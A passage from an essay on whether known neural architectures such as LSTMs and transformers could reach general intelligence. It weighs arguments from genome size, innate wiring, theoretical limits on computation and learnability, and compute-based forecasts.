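Allen and Greaves also considered AI built from scratch, and expected the brake to slow that too. So far it seems to have slowed neuroscience more than AI. Gardner's *Where are the cores in this thing?* describes neurobiologists learning more about the complexity of the brain's circuits while engineers built powerful networks that don't resemble them. Builders do have to understand the learning process. For example, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had to work out why error signals fade before they could design the LSTM. A version of the brake might therefore apply to learning algorithms, but they are a much smaller subject than human cognition.

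### What fits in the genome

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. One argument there challenges the first step, that intelligence needs a huge number of separately designed mechanisms. Kurzweil points out that the genome contains the brain's design and is fairly small.

Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits:

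3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 million bytes

Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows one byte per letter, four times what a letter can carry. Kurzweil rounds the genome's information content to 800 million bytes, then removes repetition, since one sequence alone occurs hundreds of thousands of times, which leaves about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of this to the brain, or 25 million bytes, equal to a million lines of code, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. His estimates for the compressed genome have varied, from 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* to between 30 and 100 million in a *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

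For comparison, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how much information a full list of the brain's connections would need. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 trillion bytes

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and 18 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The genome can't list the connections. It has to hold rules for growing a brain, and the brain has to get the rest from development and experience.

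Trained artificial networks are also much larger than the code that defines and trains them. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 billion bytes at two bytes each, but a few thousand lines of code can define and train a transformer. Kurzweil's argument therefore makes the general approach look reasonable, because a very complicated human mind also seems to develop from a much shorter set of instructions.

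### A short program can be hard to find

The biologist PZ Myers called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false". He argued, in a piece Gizmodo republished, that the genome holds molecular tools and conditional logic that let cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain then takes shape through interactions between cells, of which biologists understand only a tiny fraction. The NESS (2010) points out that Kurzweil and Myers agree that nobody could work out the brain from the genome alone. They disagree about whether we can judge the brain's complexity from the genome's size.

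Myers is right that the genome isn't a complete specification. A gene gives the order of the building blocks in a protein, but physics determines how the protein folds into its working shape. A simulation of development would have to include that physics. But the same physics operates in livers and leaves, so it can hardly contain a plan for intelligence. Chance also affects development, which is one reason identical twins have different brains, but it can't be the source of a design that all human brains share. The environment adds much more information, as training data does for a network. So 25 million bytes understates the information a brain needs, but that doesn't mean somebody must design every connection.

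If the genome can hold the equivalent of a million lines of code, it could specify a thousand mechanisms averaging 1,000 lines each. The genome argument therefore rules out trillions of separately specified parts, but not a mind made of a thousand specialized modules. Allen and Greaves could accept that number without changing their argument much.

Even a very short program can be almost impossible to find. A modern encryption key may be only 16 bytes long, and no computer could find it by trying all the possibilities. There are about 10 to the power of 60 million possible programs of 25 million bytes. Many of them might produce intelligence, but nobody knows what fraction. Evolution found at least one, using a vast number of living animals as trials, which matters for forecasts of how much compute a similar search might need. Researchers have better methods than blind trial, such as gradient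 descent, which searches for the weights automatically, but people still have to find a suitable architecture and learning rule.

Short programs can also take a long time to run. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction fits in one sentence, but following it takes an enormous amount of computation. We can therefore infer little from the size of the genome about how much computation training takes.

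Kurzweil expected people to avoid a blind search by studying the brain directly. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), Myers objected that Kurzweil had offered no method for this, and predicted "a long hard slog" in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development. That was a fair prediction about understanding the brain, but language models have advanced before that work is finished.

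### What animals can do at birth

Zador, a neuroscientist, draws a different conclusion from the small genome. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome encodes it as rules for wiring the brain. Young animals are often competent too early for learning to explain their abilities. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig tunnels of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

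Natural selection should favour ability that is present at birth over ability that has to be learned, if both lead to the same adult performance. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive their first month, and they will reproduce sooner. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for instincts to adapt, or when it leads to a better final result. A fruit-eating animal might have an innate tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

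Innate structure can also support learning. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, using brain cells that each become active in a particular place. The tendency to form a map is innate, but each rat has to learn which cell stands for which place.

Gary Marcus has long defended innate structure. In his 2004 book *The Birth of the Mind*, he argued that a small number of genes can build an elaborate mind, because genes work like conditional instructions that different cells can reuse in different combinations. A small genome is therefore weak evidence against innate knowledge. In 2018 he proposed that AI should start with built-in ways of representing objects, places and causes, and of applying rules to variables. He wanted programmers to supply some of the learning machinery he thinks children have from the start, rather than type in facts about the world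 as they did in early AI.

### An artificial genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be useful because it forces evolution to keep general wiring rules and discard accidental details. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, built a small artificial version of this bottleneck.

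The experiment used two networks. The larger was a perceptron with 636,010 parameters that classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The smaller represented the genome. It took a ten-bit label for each of two neurons in the perceptron and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons built the whole perceptron.

Shuvaev and colleagues then alternated between learning and inheritance. They trained the perceptron for a while, adjusted the genome network to reproduce the new weights, and used the genome network to build the next perceptron. After 500 rounds, a genome of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller than the perceptron, produced newborn networks that classified 94% of the test digits correctly before any training. A fully trained perceptron reached about 98%, and guessing would get 10%. Even a genome of 613 parameters gave 79%. When the researchers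 shuffled a newborn network's weights, its accuracy fell to chance, so its accuracy depended on the particular pattern of connections.

The experiment shows that a fairly small set of rules can encode a useful skill, but not that evolution could find those rules the same way. The method passes an individual's learned weights back into the genome, which animals can't do. The brain would also need compression about 2,000 times stronger.

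Innate wiring helped less with learning speed. On CIFAR-10, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. It then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy by training. A network started from the digit-reading genome learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one started from random weights.

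Some results were better. A genome from CIFAR-10 helped a network learn to recognize house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data with the genome and 4.8 with direct copying. So the bottleneck extracted some general visual features. Still, these experiments give only mixed support to Zador's 2019 argument that innate wiring lets animals learn very quickly. A better starting point wouldn't do much to reduce the thousands of examples a language model needs for each new skill.

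### A cortex that learns from scratch

The opposing view is that most of the human brain starts with little knowledge and learns by a common rule. This view usually concerns the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, which makes up most of the human brain and supports language and reasoning. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil describes the neocortex as about 300 million copies of one module, each with roughly 100 neurons that learn to recognize a pattern. He admits that this conflicts with much of neuroscience, which looks for different algorithms in different regions. Steve Byrnes holds a broader version of the view, estimating that about 96% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and the cerebellum, while the brainstem and hypothalamus supply innate reflexes and drives.

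Supporters of this view cite how similar the cortex looks from one region to another, and cases where one region takes over another's work. In some experiments, surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which then developed responses to visual patterns. In people who have been blind from an early age, parts of the visual cortex become active when they read Braille. These cases would be surprising if each region could run only its own inherited program.

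Zador accepts part of this, noting that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex and that the neocortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit. Much of his evidence for instinct doesn't concern the cortex. Spiders have no neocortex, and a colt's first steps depend heavily on the spinal cord and brainstem. Byrnes could accept that these skills are innate without changing his view of the cortex.

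Faces are a harder case. Zador points to a cortical area that specializes in them, and to patients who permanently lose much of their ability to recognize faces after damage there. But a shared learning rule can also produce specialized areas if different areas receive different signals. Zador also cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. That preference looks innate, though older parts of the brain might produce it by directing the monkey's attention. I find the evidence for a widely shared learning rule fairly convincing, but it doesn't establish that the cortex starts blank, since evolution could have tuned the rule and the layout of the connections between areas.

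If a lot is innate after all, networks may have to learn during training what animals inherit. Zador himself suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples. On this account, innateness helps explain why networks need so much data, but it doesn't stop them from learning the same things. Zador gives convolution as an example of the kind of wiring that evolution might supply. Vision transformers build in much less of that structure, yet they matched convolutional networks when both had billions of images. Enough data made up for the missing structure, although people might not be able to collect that much in every field.

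Zador also argues that what people call general intelligence is really a specialized set of human abilities, so only a machine structured like a brain could match it. In 2019 he wrote that networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that scaling up seemed unlikely to change this. His claim about language has not held up, since transformers now write fluently and solve hard problems even though they don't much resemble a cortex. They may be able to do this because human text contains so much of what human brains produce. His claim is easier to defend for physical skills such as loading a dishwasher, which are less fully recorded in text.

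### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Even if the brain runs one simple learning rule, most of its intelligence could come from what that rule has learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson debated this in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep principles. He points to chimpanzees, whose brains are similar in design to ours and about a third of the size. Humans became far more intelligent than chimpanzees in the few million years since our common ancestor, which suggests to him that a few changes to the right algorithm can greatly increase intelligence.

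Hanson thinks "intelligence" is mostly a summary word for a large collection of tools and knowledge. He attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees largely to culture. Once our ancestors could share what they learned, each generation could add to it, and a person who had to start from nothing wouldn't get far. He thinks the content of a mind matters more than its architecture, and he doesn't expect any single discovery to improve a mind very much.

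In 2017, a version of AlphaGo learned to beat its predecessors without training on human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple architecture can replace a great deal of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that Go has simple rules and might need much less variety than the world does. The same disagreement could arise about almost any success in a game.

Byrnes's view is closer to Yudkowsky's. He expects an undiscovered, brain-like algorithm with a fairly simple core to replace language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says this algorithm would need very little compute to get from a random start to general intelligence, and wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities the way language models do.

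If Yudkowsky or Byrnes is right, a few insights about architecture should matter enormously, and most later adjustments should bring modest gains. Adjusting a design that lacks those insights might never lead to general intelligence. If Hanson is right, progress should come from many contributions, none of them decisive, and a good share of them should add knowledge or tools without changing the architecture.

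Byrnes relates the record since 2018 to a narrower dispute about how quickly researchers run out of ways to improve a method. One side expects them to quickly approach the best efficiency that the available hardware and data allow. The other expects thousands of person-years of further discoveries to make the method many times more efficient. Byrnes estimates a less than tenfold efficiency gain since the transformer, which fits the first view better. He takes this as mild support for his expectation that a new kind of algorithm could improve very suddenly, but warns that the comparison isn't strong evidence and his estimate may be wrong.

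That doesn't settle the argument with Hanson, who would also expect small gains from architecture if content matters more. Patel and Han found that better text helped more than better model recipes, at least in small models. Companies also pay experts to create training tasks in one field after another, which looks much like assembling a large collection of tools. But a single kind of network now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which once needed separate systems. That counts against any version of Hanson's view in which engineers have to build most of the tools separately.

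The record fits a simple learner with very complicated contents better than either view in its pure form. It is also evidence against the idea that a small team with one insight could have skipped the expensive training, at least by this route. It provides little evidence about Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, because he doesn't think language models have it.

### Inventions and accumulated changes

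Some people who expect a new architecture argue from the history of technology. Nobody invented the airplane by improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. Evolution and gradient descent can get a long way by small steps because each works on a common material, DNA or a network's weights, and the intermediate versions still work. Human inventors have no such material, the argument goes, so they have to jump between designs. General intelligence would then probably come from a line of research that is out of favour today, however much engineers improve the transformer.

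The reply is that steady progress requires only many separate improvements that add up, not a smooth path between designs. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 changes to nearly every part of the system cut the training time 15-fold, or by an average of about 12% per change. The transformer built on earlier work with attention, and Hestness and colleagues found smooth curves for recurrent language models, so predictable improvement doesn't depend on the transformer.

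Performance can also rise fairly smoothly when a new design replaces an old one. Cars weren't developed from horses, but in 1910 they were only a little better than horses for many journeys. A new technology often starts out worse than its rival and gradually improves, and most people notice it only once it is slightly better.

The reply works better against predictions of a sudden leap than against the claim that something is missing. A 15-fold cut in training time lets a model reach an existing level of ability sooner, but nobody has shown that enough such changes would let it keep learning from a few examples throughout its working life. Still, if the missing piece does come from an unfashionable line of research, that line could be an old one. Recurrent networks were out of favour for years before Danieli and colleagues trained them at seven billion parameters, and by then researchers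 had added most of the transformer's other parts to them.

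## What theory says can be computed and learned

Experiments only test an architecture at the sizes people have tried, but mathematical results can cover every size. They might show that a particular architecture could never reach general intelligence, or that it would with enough compute. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit involved. Some sceptics say that no computer could produce human-level language, or that any computer would take impossibly long. Others say that language models can't represent the necessary computation, or can't learn it from any amount of data people could collect. A few deny that human language is a computation at all.

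The physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof that human thought involves something no ordinary computer can reproduce. If he is right, neither old nor new architectures can reach general intelligence. Most theorists working on the question assume he is wrong and study what a computer would need to reach it.

### Searching every program

With unlimited compute, the design of the learner hardly matters. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter showed this with AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, an agent that no computer can run exactly. He outlined AIXItl in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and gave a fuller account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The builder chooses a maximum program length l, in bits, and a maximum running time t for each step, and the agent searches all programs within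 those limits.

Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. A bad program could win with an inflated estimate, so Hutter admits only programs with a mathematical proof that their estimates are never too high. The procedure is:

1. Write out every possible string of a chosen length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs of this kind.
2. Discard any program longer than l.
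3. Run all the remaining programs on what the agent has observed so far. Stop any that exceed t and set their estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, observe the result, and go back to step 3.

Hutter proved that no program within the limits can do better, as measured by these provable estimates. There are about 2^l programs of l bits, so each step takes about t × 2^l operations.

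If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, then 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. A computer that had done 10¹⁸ operations a second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10³⁶. The 10³² FLOP that the *AI 2040* proposal would allow by 2035 is enough for one operation on every program of 106 bits, or about 13 characters. A thousand times more compute would raise that length by only 10 bits.

Checking the proofs takes even more computation, because a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. If l_P is 2,000 bits, step 1 takes about l_P² × 2^l_P operations, or roughly 10^608. Hutter acknowledges both computing requirements and calls the factor of 2^l unreasonably large.

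His guarantee also excludes any program that acts well but has no short proof that its estimates are sound. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a trained network with billions of weights, so it may not cover the systems most people now have in mind.

AIXItl supports the weakest version of the claim that old ideas could reach general intelligence with enough compute. It uses only ideas that researchers had before 2017, and if any provably sound program of limited size is generally intelligent, AIXItl would match it. But the program its search finds doesn't have to be a neural network, so this result doesn't show what an LSTM could do.

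### What networks can represent

Training changes only a network's weights, so it can succeed only if some setting of the weights produces the right behaviour. The universal approximation theorems, which date from around 1989, show that a perceptron with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough.

A network with a single input shows why. One hidden unit can switch on at 0.3 and another can cancel it from 0.4, leaving a bump between the two. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. With many inputs, though, this method needs far too many bumps. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range into ten parts gives 10^784 combinations to cover. The perceptron that Shuvaev and colleagues trained needed far fewer parameters, because real digits are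 much more regular than arbitrary patterns. The theorems don't establish how regular intelligent behaviour is, or whether gradient descent would find the right weights.

The theory helps to locate the disagreement. LeCun says that language models lack a model of the world. Guerzhoy argues that a large enough network could probably represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text. He finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are likewise about what a network can learn, not what it can represent.

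A perceptron takes a fixed number of inputs, while a recurrent network can go on reading and computing indefinitely. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The network stores an unlimited list of symbols in the digits of a single number q. To add a symbol to the list, it computes

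- q/4 + 1/4 for a 0
- q/4 + 3/4 for a 1

Starting from q = 0, adding a 1 gives 0.75, and then adding a 0 gives 0.4375. Any value below 0.5 means the last symbol added was a 0. Subtracting 1/4 and multiplying by 4 removes that symbol and brings back 0.75. Two numbers like this can represent the parts of a Turing machine's tape on either side of the place it is reading.

Each symbol takes two bits, so a 16-bit number can hold at most eight symbols. Storing a million symbols in a single number would take two million bits. Real networks have a fixed set of numbers with fixed precision, so their memory is finite and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

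A laptop, which we call a general-purpose computer, also has finite memory, but its owner can add storage without changing the processor. An LSTM's memory is built into the network, so enlarging it means training a new one. The theorem shows that recurrence itself doesn't prevent general computation, but it doesn't show that any LSTM of a practical size can do what a person does.

### Parity and shallow circuits

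A transformer applies the same number of layers to each token, however long the text is, which limits what it can compute in one pass. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a shallow circuit can do anything a transformer does in one pass, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This assumption is realistic because the logarithm grows so slowly.

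These circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow moderately with the length of the input, but the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay fixed. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. Extra precision gives a recurrent network extra memory, but it doesn't seem to help a transformer in the same way. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that transformers remain in this class even with far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

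The designs differ in how they handle parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the network reads a 1. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means the count is odd.

A shallow circuit can compute parity too. One row of gates can check whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. For the same string, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting them gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which again means odd. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a transformer computing parity.

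Learning parity is much harder for a transformer. Attention takes averages, so changing one bit in a string of 1,000 moves the average by only 0.001, yet the answer has to flip. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so the averages for 500 and 501 ones round to the same number. Transformers trained on short strings usually fail on longer ones, even though suitable weights exist.

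Other problems probably lie outside TC⁰. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups many times. A recurrent network can follow the ball with very little memory. Most theorists believe that no shallow threshold circuit can do this for arbitrarily many swaps, but nobody has proved it.

Writing out intermediate steps removes both difficulties. For parity, the model can write the running answer after each bit, so each new token depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. For the cups, it can write the ball's position after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer that can write enough steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The limit on shallow circuits still applies to each token, but not to the whole chain.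 This is the mathematical version of the reply to Byrnes's worry about the transformer's fixed number of layers.

The model loses some speed in return, because it has to write its steps in order, just as an LSTM has to read its input in order. It also has to learn which steps to write, from worked examples or rewards.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit results from parallelism, and that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar weaknesses. Danieli and colleagues needed only three rounds of correction to compute the memories of their renovated LSTMs in parallel. A fixed number of such rounds is a fairly shallow computation, so on ordinary text those networks probably weren't using much of the step-by-step power that a recurrent network has in theory.

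### Copying with a fixed memory

The recurrent network has the opposite weakness. It can follow a long chain of steps, but its memory has a fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) studied this limit in *Repeat After Me* using the simple task of repeating a string.

A memory with b bits has 2^b possible states. To repeat any string correctly, the network must end up in a different state for every possible string, so b must be at least as large as the number of bits of information in the string. A recurrent layer that stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits of memory. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the layer can hold at most about 4,200 random tokens, and 32 such layers can hold at most about 134,000. Ordinary text is more predictable, so more of it could fit in the same memory, but a trained network is unlikely to use its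 memory anywhere near perfectly.

A transformer can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and writing whatever came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to copy strings exponentially long relative to the network's size. In their experiments, transformers also learned to copy more efficiently than models with a fixed-size memory, and handled strings longer than those in training better. Among large pretrained language models, transformers were much better at copying and at retrieving information from their context. This fits the poor recall of the GRUs that Mishra and colleagues trained.

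A fixed memory is a serious handicap for an LSTM working alone, but it may matter less for general intelligence if the LSTM is part of a larger system. An LSTM that could reread its source, or search a file for the passage it needs, would not have to hold everything in memory. People can't recite a long report after one reading either, but they can look at it again. Trainers would still have to teach the LSTM when to look back, and each rereading would take time.

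### A proof that learning is intractable

Even if some setting of the weights would produce general intelligence, training has to find it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that finding it by learning from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time.

In a thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n bits, with a behaviour people might show in it. She must find a program A, no larger than a given size K, that behaves roughly as people do.

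The requirement is very lenient. B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that are human-like in situation s. The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random choice. If 4 of the 16 possible behaviors in each situation are human-like, this rate is 25%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to be human-like 25.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can also be as small as that margin.

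To show that this is still too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string x of n bits with a single bit y, and promises that one of two cases holds:

1. An efficient program of size k or less predicts y correctly every time.
2. No program of size k or less predicts y correctly with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

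If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the margin in the second case is 1/2^100, or about 10⁻³⁰. The two cases are very different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. (This depends on the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems, which includes many scheduling and routing puzzles, has no fast solution.)

Now suppose that a fast learning method M could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. Then it could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

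1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K = k, and run M on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise answer that the second does.

In the first case a good program exists, so M should find one that beats chance by a noticeable margin. In the second, no program of the allowed size can beat chance by that much. Detecting an advantage of 0.01% takes about 100 million test examples, a large but still polynomial number. Running M and testing its output would therefore be a fast way to tell the two cases apart. By Hirahara's result no fast way exists, so M can't exist.

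From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of human complexity will consume astronomical resources. They say any system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that looks human in casual use but fails under careful testing. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

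If all this holds, it applies to new architectures as well as old ones, because M can be any method. The claim about unlimited compute would still stand, because exponentially long searches such as AIXItl's can solve intractable problems. A finished mind could also run quickly, because the theorem concerns the computation needed to find the program.

### Whose behaviour the theorem covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step where M receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof requires one that learns from any distribution a fast program can sample from. If a method worked very well on human behaviour but failed on the strange distributions in Hirahara's problem, which is possible, the proof would not reach its contradiction.

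Some of those distributions are unlearnable. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can't work out the rule from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Human behaviour is far more structured. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. Photographs also have regularities that random pixels lack.

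Guerzhoy says that the paper, and van Rooij in a post on X, imply that the proof's restriction to distributions a fast program can sample from is important. If human thought is a fast computation, human behaviour belongs to that class. But the class also includes hash functions and endless strings of gibberish, so a proof that it contains something unlearnable doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

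To show that the argument is flawed, he replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also imply that learning to classify those images is intractable, although convolutional networks do it well. It would imply the same about sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 255, which is trivial to learn.

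Defenders might answer that benchmark scores exaggerate what these systems can do. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI systems look human-like in loose tests but fail strict ones, and they say that existing systems fall short even of their lenient standard. That last claim is hard to defend, because the theorem requires only a small margin over chance, which a model can achieve while still making many mistakes that humans wouldn't. A random guess at the next token has about one chance in 50,000 of being right, and a language model with a perplexity of 10 does thousands of times better, often after reading thousands of tokens of context.

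The theorem itself concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, so a successful language model doesn't refute it. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the situations a person faces are complex enough to make the computation infeasible. Even a correct proof of intractability for human behaviour would leave open whether the necessary training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁷⁰.

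Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is the classic example of a hard problem, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves only two variables. Showing that SAT is hard in the worst case therefore doesn't show that a particular SAT puzzle is hard. In his view, van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is a hard case, and nobody has shown that it is an easy one.

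They also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a low target. Guerzhoy accepts that these conditions make her task easier. But having to learn from arbitrary distributions may make it much harder, so the idealized problem isn't necessarily easier than the real one.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

Human behaviour might include unlearnable examples, because people can follow an algorithm with pen and paper. For instance, D could include the results of a hash function that a person worked out by hand. Guerzhoy replies that each step may be easy to learn if the data include the person's written working, just as running totals make parity easy for a transformer. Without the working, Guerzhoy argues, the task becomes artificial, like predicting coded messages without the secret key. Most algorithms that people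 carry out by hand are also already known, and a learner could find many of them as computer code in its training data.

A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Much of this bias comes from the architecture. All learners perform equally well on average over all possible problems, but some do much better than others on the problems people care about, as convolutional networks did on images. A theorem that covers every method on arbitrary data applies equally to the LSTM and the transformer, and it can't rule out a design whose biases happen to suit human behaviour.

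Human learning is a problem for any such proof. Children learn to talk and behave like those around them from limited examples, using brains that van Rooij and colleagues are willing to treat as computers. If learning human behaviour from examples were intractable for every method, children couldn't do it either. A defender could reply that evolution has given children brains like those of the people they learn from. But that would mean the right inductive bias makes the problem manageable, and the question would then be whether engineers can find a bias that is good enough.

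In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy extends the argument to evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced organisms that use language. If a physical process can't feasibly do that, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the standard assumption that hard problems have no fast solution is wrong. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption.

That argument works against the broad claim that making human-level minds is intractable. It is weaker against the formal problem, because Dr. Ingenia has to match a particular set of behaviours, while evolution only had to produce some creature that survived and reproduced.

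Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. A valid proof in either direction would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which cognitive scientists can't yet provide. He expects that if a human-level system is possible, someone will demonstrate one before anyone proves that it can exist.

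## What the question means for forecasts

No one has proved that known methods can or cannot produce general intelligence, so forecasters have to work with probabilities. They also have to specify an amount of compute, because nobody can score a forecast about "enough" compute.

### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed such an amount in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where an OOM is an order of magnitude. He imagined that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with matching increases in memory and bandwidth, and asked what people could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had. GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, each took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Equally ambitious projects would have had about 10³⁵ FLOP.

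He sketched five of them, all made from parts that existed in 2020:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. It learns by reinforcement learning on 30,000 different games, and also by predicting text, images and video. (AlphaStar itself contains both a transformer and an LSTM.)
- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a transformer of 10¹⁷ parameters. People write a library of prompts and tools for it, and ordinary software chains these together so that some calls split up a task, others do the pieces and others combine the results. An evolutionary search then improves the chains.
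- Crystal Nights evolves creatures with many kinds of bodies and brains in a simulated world that rewards intelligence.
- Skunkworks joins engineering simulations to an evolutionary search for better designs. A small search of this kind had already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft. Two of them together reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for two conventional ones.
- Neuromorph copies the rough layout of a scanned brain, using a standard model of the neuron. It fills in the missing details at random and searches for versions that learn.

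Some of the budgets are tight. Training the transformer in Amp(GPT-7) on 10¹⁷ tokens takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND. The search then runs 50,000 chains for 50,000 generations, with 100 million calls per chain in each generation. At two operations per parameter, the search adds 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which uses up nearly all of the budget. This estimate assumes that each call produces a single token. With a thousand tokens per call, the search would have to be a thousand times smaller. The transformer would also need about 70,000 times as many training tokens as Chinchilla, and the thought experiment includes no extra data.

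Kokotajlo put the chance that such projects would produce transformative AI at 90%, where "transformative" means as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His own reasoning suggested 99%, but he lowered it to allow for other people's views and for things he hadn't thought of. After hearing objections he came down to about 80%.

These figures are only loosely related to the claim about older architectures. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would test whether the networks of 2020 were good enough. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph search for a design, so they might succeed with an architecture that nobody had thought of. Skunkworks could transform the world through better machines without being generally intelligent. Someone could accept the 90% figure and still expect every network design from before 2020 to fail.

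### Worms and simulated brains

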